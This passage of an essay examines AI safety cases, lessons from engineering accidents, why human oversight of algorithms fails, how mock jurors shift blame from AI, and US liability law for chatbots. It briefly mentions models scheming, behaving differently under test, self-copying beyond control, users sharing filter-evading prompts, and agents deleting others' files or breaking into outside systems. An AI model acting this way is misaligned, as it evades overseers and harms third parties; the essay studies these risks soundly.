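But the multiplication assumes that the three failures are independent, and the remaining doubt suggests that they aren't. If a patient writes that her leg "feels like a sausage", the software and the chatbot may both misunderstand her, and the summary the nurse reads may be wrong too. If the chatbot reassures 80% of the patients whom the software overlooks, and the nurse approves three quarters of those answers, the clinic misses 10 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 clots a year, six times as many as it claimed, even if all the evidence in the table is accurate.

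A reader can find this mistake only because the clinic wrote out its argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposed template for AI safety cases because it goes directly from the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

### How safety work becomes paperwork

The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft when one of them, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official report on the accident, traced the danger to design changes that manufacturers had made between about 1969 and 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

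The safety case listed the fire hazard as number H73, but BAE Systems, the contractor, never properly assessed it. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classed H73 as "tolerable" without adequate grounds. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

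Haddon-Cave put much of this down to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believe a safety case's conclusion have little reason to read its argument. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he added that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. He still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

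In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), the safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan explain more generally how this happens. They distinguish the activities organisations carry out to manage safety, such as risk assessments and reports, from the prevention of injury. Preventing injury is very hard to measure, so evidence of the activities takes its place. In a 2020 talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan described a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with non-toxic weedkiller. Rae and Provan suggested that regulators encourage such documents because an inspector can ask for a document at any time but cannot watch every crew at work.

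*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that the safety staff it studied at work concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety to others. Often they could not say what a task was meant to achieve. Organisations do need to demonstrate their safety to keep the trust of customers and regulators, and some of the paperwork does reduce injuries, but few people check which parts do.

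Some activities look like tests but leave everyone as confident as before, whatever the true danger. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this probative blindness and define it as activity that gives people more confidence in safety than is justified by what it reveals about real problems. They found examples in the records of four major failures.

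The maker of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion battery drove a nail through a single cell in 2006 and concluded from this one documented test that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. It also scanned every finished battery for defects, but with settings too coarse to show the debris and wrinkles it was looking for. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft failed when a short circuit in one cell spread to others. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the crew tested the cement seal of an oil well, and the pressure rose when it should have stayed at zero. They explained the reading away, took another from a different pipe and accepted that result. The well blew out and 11 people died.

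The battery scan could not have revealed the problem. The pressure test did, but the crew did not believe the result. A clinic could make either mistake. It might test its chatbot only on textbook descriptions of blood clots, or see a failed test and decide the question was unrealistic. Rae and Alexander chose failures in which false beliefs about safety played a significant part, so their cases show how probative blindness happens but not how common it is.

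In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that could not have worked even with careful people in charge. They cover disasters that nobody knows how to manage, such as an enormous oil spill at sea or a nuclear war, and they mainly reassure the public that someone is in control. The Nimrod safety case failed differently, since competent engineers could have found and fixed the fire risk. Staff can also rehearse and improve the clinic's plan for handling wrong medical advice. A developer's plan for regaining control of an AI model that had copied itself to outside computers would be closer to Clarke's examples, at least until someone had tested it under realistic conditions.

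### What carries over to AI

AI companies can adopt much of this directly by keeping a hazard log, changing the design before adding warnings, and naming the person who accepts the remaining risk. Most safety cases for advanced AI have so far borrowed less, according to Feakins and colleagues. These safety cases usually rely on tests that found no dangerous behaviour in the finished model. The critics say that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that a test plane that doesn't crash is only part of the evidence. An AI developer could also start safety work earlier, for example by changing its training methods to limit what a model can contribute to a weapon.

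The choice of hazards also matters. One influential framework for AI safety cases covers only catastrophes, which it describes as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A developer could follow it fully without considering harm to an individual, such as the patient with the swollen calf.

Other parts of the method are harder to transfer. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick because thousands of similar valves have run for years under similar conditions. A language model has no stable failure rate, since its errors depend on what people ask it and can change with the next update. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. The researchers measured those rates in tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

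People also adapt to safeguards. Some users look for wording that gets past a filter and then share it. A filter that stopped 99% of last month's attempts may stop far fewer once a successful prompt spreads. Safety engineers would have to plan for this foreseeable misuse, but the tests that support their plan go out of date much faster than tests of a mechanical part such as a valve.

Engineers also cannot inspect a large model and explain why it will behave safely, as they could with a simple machine. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, to struggle with systems this complex. A safety case for such a model therefore has to rely heavily on tests of its behaviour, and if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, the results would not show how it behaves in use.

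The usual calculation also cannot rank one system above another if even a tiny probability of human extinction counts as an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the ALARP rule eases this problem. The rule seems to help only if someone limits the severity. Without a limit, no cost is disproportionate to the risk, so the rule would forbid the developer to release anything.

Reviewers have begun to apply the older engineering standards to AI safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme. The company had identified important objections to its argument but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers responded that nobody can accept a residual risk while such objections remain unanswered. They also noted that the company had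 not analysed how much confidence its claims needed. These gaps did not show that the model was dangerous. The reviewers could identify them because Google DeepMind had written down its reasoning, and a list of test scores would not have revealed them.

In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case encourages bias because it puts researchers in the position of trying to argue that a model is safe. Haddon-Cave similarly criticized military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies. A reader of the Redwood Research blog replied to Greenblatt that calling the document a "risk report" would hardly change what people write in it. The reader is probably right. Giving a second team the job of attacking the argument would help more, because its members would succeed by finding faults.

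Greenblatt also doubts that companies will meet a demanding standard. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025) considers safety cases that might have to show a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. No developer could support such a figure with a record of past failures, as an airline can for engine faults, so the figure would depend almost entirely on the quality of the argument.

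### Accidents despite sound engineering

Even a company that did all this well would sometimes injure people. HSE tells its inspectors to expect occasional harm even where a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, since only stopping the activity would eliminate the risk. If the clinic adopted the first two measures in the table and its estimates were right, it would still miss a clot about once every twenty years.

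After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with two properties. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises these properties. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices can make a system more dangerous by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

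Neumann and Singh describe how something similar could happen with a chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes that he is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies the combination as a crisis. The chatbot answers with a crisis response, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended.

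A company could easily use Perrow's theory as an excuse by calling any accident normal, much as programmers have long treated bugs as unavoidable. But Perrow concluded that people should not build systems prone to such accidents if the consequences would be extremely serious, so a company that cites him has to explain why it built one. Dulac and colleagues find even that conclusion too pessimistic, because backup devices were the only engineering remedy he considered. Designers can also make a system simpler and its parts less dependent on each other. Air traffic control, for instance, keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. The employer could similarly leave time for correction by having someone talk to the employee before the system files a report.

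## How blame moves to supervisors, users, victims and the model

Accidents in complex systems have many causes, but people often look for one culprit, and the nearest candidate is whoever was operating the system at the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A person acts as a moral crumple zone when they protect a technology by taking the blame for it, despite having limited control over it.

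One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly without several of the aircraft's usual protections. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, losing lift. He needed to lower the nose to recover, but it had risen so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again, so the correct action set off an alarm. The two pilots at the controls also could not feel each other's inputs, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

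French investigators listed several causes, including the pilots' training and the feedback they received. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. CNN mentioned this only in the second half of its story.

Elish argues that the rules encouraged this reading of the accident. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Under the certification standard, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But decades of research show that people are bad at taking over in an emergency, and that they lose skills they rarely use. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, but she objects to who takes the blame when it fails.

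The operator does not always take the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians had no sign of a malfunction except their patients' pain, and investigators had been working on the case for months by the time the public heard about it. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after highly publicised accidents, when the press needs an explanation before investigators have one.

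### Why oversight policies often fail

Governments often require a human reviewer to protect against bad automated decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals of this kind. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others stress that officials may overrule the machine, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

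Green found problems with all three approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by employing someone to approve every decision. Officials who are free to overrule an algorithm often do so badly, or fail to do so when they should. London police officers using live facial recognition believed the computer's matches three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges did overrule algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but often to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Some official guidance would treat these judges' frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign of real oversight.

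Policies that demand "meaningful" input usually expect reviewers to understand the algorithm and to think for themselves. But in several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust the algorithm more, even when it was wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, persisted after training and explicit instructions to check its output.

Green's second criticism is that these policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. If that discretion does little to correct errors, the public gets a false sense of security. Responsibility also moves from the agency leaders who chose the algorithm to frontline staff who had no say in it. The agency can then blame those staff for mistakes they were unlikely to catch.

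Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works. They could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. The test of whether the clinic's nurse catches planted errors would provide such evidence.

Reviewers sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers see a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. A 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Green cites, found that the workers overrode many of the algorithm's errors, probably because they could compare the score with a report about the family. Green also cites a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse, so the Allegheny result shows only that the failures Green describes are avoidable in at least some jobs.

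### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) judges human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It warns that a badly designed system can make people responsible for preventing harm they have no power to prevent. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, be able to intervene effectively, and share the aims of the oversight. Both papers also treat lack of time as a cause of failed oversight.

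The clinic's nurse might meet or miss the practical conditions as follows.

| Condition | What the nurse needs | How the clinic could deny it to her |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to read each conversation and think about it | At 20 reviews an hour she has three minutes each, even for a difficult case |
| Knowledge | The whole conversation, and a list of the chatbot's known weaknesses | The software shows her a summary that leaves out the long flight |
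| Authority | Permission to hold back any answer she doubts | Her manager reprimands her whenever the queue grows |
| A usable way to intervene | A button that sends the patient straight to a doctor | She can only approve or reject, and a rejected patient gets no advice |

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish between reviewers who can only stop a system, those who make the final choice, and those who work with the system throughout. A driver using route-planning software might accept or reject a single route, choose from several, or help plan the trip from the start. People who can only stop a system still do an important safety job, but they are especially likely to tire, defer to the machine or lack the courage to halt it. Closer involvement gives a reviewer more influence and more insight into what the system is doing but, according to Chiodo and colleagues, it also makes responsibility for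 the result harder to assign.

The conditions are harder to meet with AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can review them. Long reliance on agents may erode the skills users need to notice mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important moments, and deployers to rotate reviewers and keep them practiced.

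Reviewers seem to notice when they have no real control. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. Some could choose from all six options. For others, an AI system greyed out the unsafe options, leaving four, two or one. In the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to judge.

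People with a single option felt less responsible than the other groups. They also made the most accurate decisions, because the AI had always left them the correct action in the earlier rounds. People with two options were not measurably more accurate than people with all six, and felt about as responsible. Everyone could also reject all the options, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

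Faas and colleagues worry that designers might offer pseudo-choices, which leave a person feeling responsible without real power to prevent harm. The study's participants were not drone experts and no real drone crashed, so professional supervisors might react differently. But the result suggests that a supervisor's sense of responsibility is weak evidence that she had control.

### Where mock jurors moved the AI's share of fault

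Some people blame the AI system itself. A court cannot make an AI system pay, so any fault that jurors would have assigned to it has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives that fault in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses. They gave 199 online mock jurors in the United States two of four written scenarios each. In every scenario, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the user and the deployer.

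| Scenario | What happened | Did the deployer help cause the harm? | Answers giving the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with AI and other software and shared the recordings. A scammer used one to trick her husband | No | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor and followed a friend's advice to fast | No | 9.5% |
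| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | Yes | 39.6% |
| Data loss | An AI system asked to fix a restaurant's slow website deleted another business's files from their shared server | Yes | 37.1% |

The researchers first taught participants a simplified legal test. A party was at fault if it had failed to take reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if that kind of harm was foreseeable. The experiment then had three phases:

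1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned legal rules that turn fault into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed who might have to pay what.

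Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both scenarios, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. All participants together gave 97 usable answers blaming the AI, each from one participant about one scenario.

Nguyen and colleagues used two benchmarks to measure how the AI's share changed. Three participants who read about the leaked manuscript illustrate the difference between the benchmarks. All three first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but their second answers differed.

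| | Victim | Deployer | User | Extra fault for victim and user, absolute measure | Extra fault, proportional measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | None |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | 0 points |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee. The extra fault for the victim and user is then the AI's original share minus the rise in the deployer's share. For the second participant, that is 15 − (47 − 40) = 8 points.

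The proportional measure assumes that the AI's share should be divided among the other three parties in proportion to the fault they already had. The deployer had 40 of the remaining 85 points, so its benchmark is 40 ÷ 85, or about 47%, of the AI's share. The second participant gave it exactly that, and the third fell 17 points short. Under both measures, the researchers ignored changes of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger.

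By the absolute measure, fault moved to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 answers (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, which leaves out two answers that had given the AI all the fault, fault moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 (27%). It went to the user alone in 13, to the victim alone in 10 and to both in 3.

Nguyen and colleagues report how many answers moved fault away from the deployer, but not how much fault the deployer received on average. In the 26 answers that did not move fault away by the absolute measure, the deployer generally received nearly all of the AI's share. One participant reasoned that if a machine cannot answer for the harm, "its creator should bear the burden". In the other 71, the deployer often received part of the AI's share, as in the second participant's answer. Such answers explain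 much of the gap between 73% and 27%. They count against the deployer's critics only if one believes that a deployer should answer for everything its AI does, a view that Nguyen and colleagues find arguable but do not insist on.

The third participant's answer would be costly for the victim. If each defendant paid only for its own fault, the deployer would owe $30,000, compared with $55,000 under the first participant's answer. The user would owe $45,000, but individual users often have less money than companies. If this user had no money, the victim would recover $30,000 of a $100,000 loss.

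The third phase tested whether jurors change their findings when they know the financial effect. Under some American rules, a small change in fault can greatly change who pays. For example, a victim with any fault may receive nothing, or a defendant with a small share may have to pay all the compensation. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned of such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 after participants learned of ordinary proportional rules. Some participants whose answers crossed it gave a new factual argument and did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which the deployer could be liable for everything.

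Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make every careless deployer or user liable for the victim's full compensation without tempting many jurors to invent fault. This rule would help victims when the user is poor, but not in the 23 answers where respondents moved the AI's fault to the victim alone.

The study's design limits what the 73% and 27% can show. No comparison group answered twice without hearing that an AI cannot bear fault, so some participants may have changed their minds anyway. All participants had university degrees, read short scenarios and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. In two scenarios the deployer had not caused the harm, so moving fault to the user or victim may have been sensible. Only about 25 of the 97 answers came from those two scenarios. Even if all 25 moved fault away from the deployer, at least 46 of the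 71 cases under the absolute measure came from scenarios in which the deployer had contributed to the harm. The proportional figure is less certain, because those 25 answers could account for almost all of its 26 cases.

### How the telling changes the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people in Britain and the United States judge a case in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants scored each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could give the AI a high score without lowering the scores of the others.

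When the user ordered the hacking, the user's average blame score was 87 and the AI's was 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. People blamed a human more for the same choice. When the roles were reversed, and the AI asked for money and the human chose to hack, the human's score was 94.

Another of the five studies added a developer who had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions, to about the same degree. They held the user less responsible than did participants who weren't told about a developer, but their view of the AI hardly changed. The drop in the user's responsibility was clearest when the user had not asked for hacking, even though this version also described the user leaving the AI unsupervised.

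Blame on the user also fell, from 50 to 28, when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, even though the user had done nothing different. Judgements that change this much with the description are a poor guide to what someone deserves. Companies therefore also have a reason to care how others describe an accident, since an account that leaves out the developer is likely to make the user look worse.

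The two experiments used different scales and scenarios, so their scores are not directly comparable. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, most participants assigned no fault to the AI, perhaps because they had just learned a legal test designed for people and companies. Carro and Lagnado instead asked for ordinary judgements about an AI that had chosen a crime.

### When a model "goes rogue"

Saying that a model "went rogue" can also leave the developer out of the explanation. Singhal objects that a model can go rogue only by crossing a limit, and that people set the limit. People also produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote the principles that shape its judgement. When the model does something alarming, blaming only the model protects all these people. Singhal calls this the mirror image of a moral crumple zone, because the machine is blamed instead of the people behind it,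 at least in the explanation if not in law.

California's law on advanced AI counts certain cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents, but that definition does not mention whoever deployed the model or gave it instructions. Nguyen and colleagues note that in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Calling those agents rogue would leave out who decided what they could access and who was supposed to be watching them. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made such decisions as well as what the model did.

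Singhal also argues that developers' safety frameworks provide security, not safety. Singhal calls a system secure if it stays within its owner's rules, and safe, following the ISO/IEC guide, if the risk across the whole system and its users is tolerable. The clinic's chatbot never broke its developer's rules, yet the patient still went home with a blood clot. Singhal accepts that security measures, such as limiting which tools a model can use, may reduce real danger, and leaves open how well the frameworks work. The argument is about whether a company may call such measures safety.

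One objection is that developers cannot foresee everything. Singhal agrees, citing an experiment in which a model trained on insecure code began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. It would be unfair to blame the first developer to encounter such a surprise for failing to predict it. But a developer can foresee that an agent with wide access might misuse it, without knowing exactly how. Carro and Lagnado similarly distinguish foreseeing that a model could attack banks from foreseeing a particular attack. Once an incident becomes public, other developers also have much less excuse for failing to foresee a similar one. Singhal would hold people to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The objection can therefore defeat a charge of carelessness, but the developer still has to account for what happened.

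A second, stronger objection is that the frameworks and laws already place duties on companies. Singhal writes that they put the model "alone, on trial", but companies clearly have duties too, at least in Europe. Singhal acknowledges that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. For high-risk systems, the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

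Singhal replies that developers still set their own limits and judge their own safeguards. This is persuasive where no outsider can overrule them, but less so where a regulator can, because developers then have to defend their judgement to someone else.

### When blaming a supervisor or user is fair

Faas and colleagues explain that philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for a harm only if the person contributed to it and understood the situation well enough. A nurse who approves an answer after reading a summary that omits the crucial fact doesn't meet the second condition. Blaming her would be fair if she had the whole conversation, enough time and a button that sent the patient to a doctor, but approved the answer without reading it because she wanted to leave early.

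The clinic can check this before anyone is hurt by giving all its nurses the same 40 planted errors. If each nurse catches about 12, the problem is the job, and replacing a nurse will change little. If one catches 12 and her colleagues each catch 35 under the same conditions, the clinic has a reason to look at her work.

Users deserve blame most clearly when they intend the harm, like the user who ordered the AI to rob banks. Careless users can deserve some blame too. The man in the weight-loss scenario knew about his kidney condition and had read a specific warning to see a doctor. Mock jurors who could no longer blame the AI gave him 64% of the fault on average. A general notice in the terms of use that AI can make mistakes would give much less reason to blame him, because it would not have told him what to do differently.

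Blaming one person fairly need not reduce the responsibility of others. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show, which, if true, is a good reason to blame her. But investigators also found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system drove. Elish adds that people were already well known to perform badly when they must watch a machine and take over at the last moment. Uber had given the driver that job, so it was responsible for relying on her attention even if she should have been watching the road.

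## How courts treat safety measures when someone is harmed

A jury could find both Uber and its safety driver careless, but it would first have to apply a legal test to each. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), people suing over dangerous chatbot conversations rely on familiar claims such as negligence and strict product liability. Negligence concerns how carefully a company behaved, while product liability concerns whether it sold something defective. A safety measure can help the company defend against either claim, but it can also provide some of the best evidence against the company.

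### The parts of a negligence claim

Suppose the clinic is in the United States and the patient with the swollen calf sues it for negligence. She has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and the clinic's safety measures can matter to all four.

| What she must show | How a measure can help the clinic | How a measure can hurt the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty:** the clinic had to take care to protect her | A clear notice that nobody reads messages at night limits what she can expect | A promise that a nurse checks every answer commits the clinic to checking carefully |
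| **Breach:** it did not take reasonable care | Good results from planted errors suggest that the review worked | Records show that the nurse had three minutes and a misleading summary |
| **Causation:** proper care would probably have prevented the injury | She read a specific warning to see a doctor and ignored it | A rule for clot symptoms, ready but switched off, would have sent her to a doctor |
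| **Damage:** she suffered a loss that the law compensates | A follow-up call catches the clot before it does any harm | Follow-up notes show how her condition got worse |

Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. If a clot had already damaged a patient's lungs when she wrote to a clinic's chatbot, even a very careless clinic would owe her nothing for that damage. A Florida pastor suing OpenAI may face a similar argument. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT caused him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs that is usually a blood clot. He would need medical evidence that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

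### Learned Hand's test

To decide whether a company breached its duty, a court asks which precautions a reasonable company would have taken. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away, Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so in practice P is the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability.

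Suppose the clinic misses 0.6 blood clots a year, and each missed clot causes an average loss of $300,000. Having the nurse read whole conversations instead of summaries would cost $25,000 a year and reduce missed clots to 0.4. That would prevent 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000 in losses a year, so the clinic is careless if it keeps using the summaries. After that change, a second nurse would cost $80,000 and reduce missed clots from 0.4 to 0.3. She would prevent only $30,000 in losses, so the clinic can reasonably decide against hiring her.

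A safety measure that works therefore also protects the company in later cases. If the clinic already missed only 0.05 clots a year, no further precaution could be worth more than $15,000 a year. The Hand test also requires less of companies than the British ALARP rule, which may require a precaution that costs more than twice what it saves.

American jurors seldom do this calculation. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. Hand conceded in 1949 that only the cost of precautions could be estimated in numbers, and often not even that. A jury that doesn't know the true figures may give the clinic credit for a review procedure that catches almost nothing.

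### Standards, internal tests and knowledge

Companies often defend themselves by showing that they followed normal practice in their industry. Judge Learned Hand's court rejected this as a complete defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. If following common practice were always enough, companies could lower their legal duty by collectively taking few precautions.

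Courts treat compliance with most safety regulations as evidence of care, but a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more, because regulators write rules for typical cases and may not have foreseen the case at hand. Some statutes give compliance more weight, as would the safe-harbour laws that several legislatures have considered for AI. A violation usually carries more weight than compliance, since in many states an unexcused violation is enough to prove breach of the duty of care.

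A company's own safety tests can count against it in court if they reveal a danger it doesn't fix. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, but Ford sold the car without changes that could have made it much safer for about $15 per vehicle. The tests were evidence that managers knew of the danger and accepted it to save money, when the design might otherwise have seemed merely careless.

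Safety monitoring can create evidence that an AI company could have known a user was in danger. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2025, are suing OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to their lawsuit, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages in his ChatGPT conversations as related to self-harm. If the parents prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have known he was in danger, but a jury would still have to decide what the company should have done when its software flagged a message.

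A company can be held liable for risks it should have known about as well as those it did know about, which reduces any legal advantage in not looking for problems. In California, a manufacturer must warn of risks that were knowable from the best scientific knowledge available, even if it never ran the tests. But a claimant without internal documents has to prove through expert witnesses that the risk was knowable, which is slower and more expensive, so a company may still benefit somewhat from not looking.

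A company's public warnings can also count as evidence that it knew of a risk. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing more advanced AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". Such a statement shows that Amodei takes the risk seriously, but it is much weaker evidence than a crash test because it does not identify a fault that the company could have fixed.

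Most American courts do not let claimants use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise leave a danger in place for fear of looking guilty. California applies this rule to negligence, but its Supreme Court declined in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) to extend it to strict product liability. Carrier Management (2025) reports that after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts about possible distress. The Raines might therefore be able to cite those controls as evidence that a safer design was possible.

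### When a product is defective

Even under strict liability, a person suing over a product has to prove that it had a defect and that the defect injured her.

American states define a defective design differently. Many require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger. For the clinic's chatbot, this might be the rule that sends anyone with a swollen leg straight to a doctor. In California, a claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, she can show that its design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. One of the Raines' arguments relies on consumer expectations.

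A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger. A good warning defeats that claim, but it does not excuse a dangerous design that the company could reasonably have changed. A clinic, for example, could not keep using a chatbot that misses obvious symptoms of a blood clot and rely on a red notice above the answers. A company's defence is especially weak if it built a safety feature but did not switch it on, because this shows that the alternative design was available.

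All of this depends on whether a chatbot is a product. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families suing OpenAI reply that the company designed ChatGPT, and that choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are design defects. Both descriptions are partly true, because millions of people use the same software, as they would a mass-produced appliance, but each receives different responses.

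*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the best-known ruling on this point. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a television character had encouraged him. In its defence, reproduced in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the claims, that product liability does not apply to services or ideas, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty.

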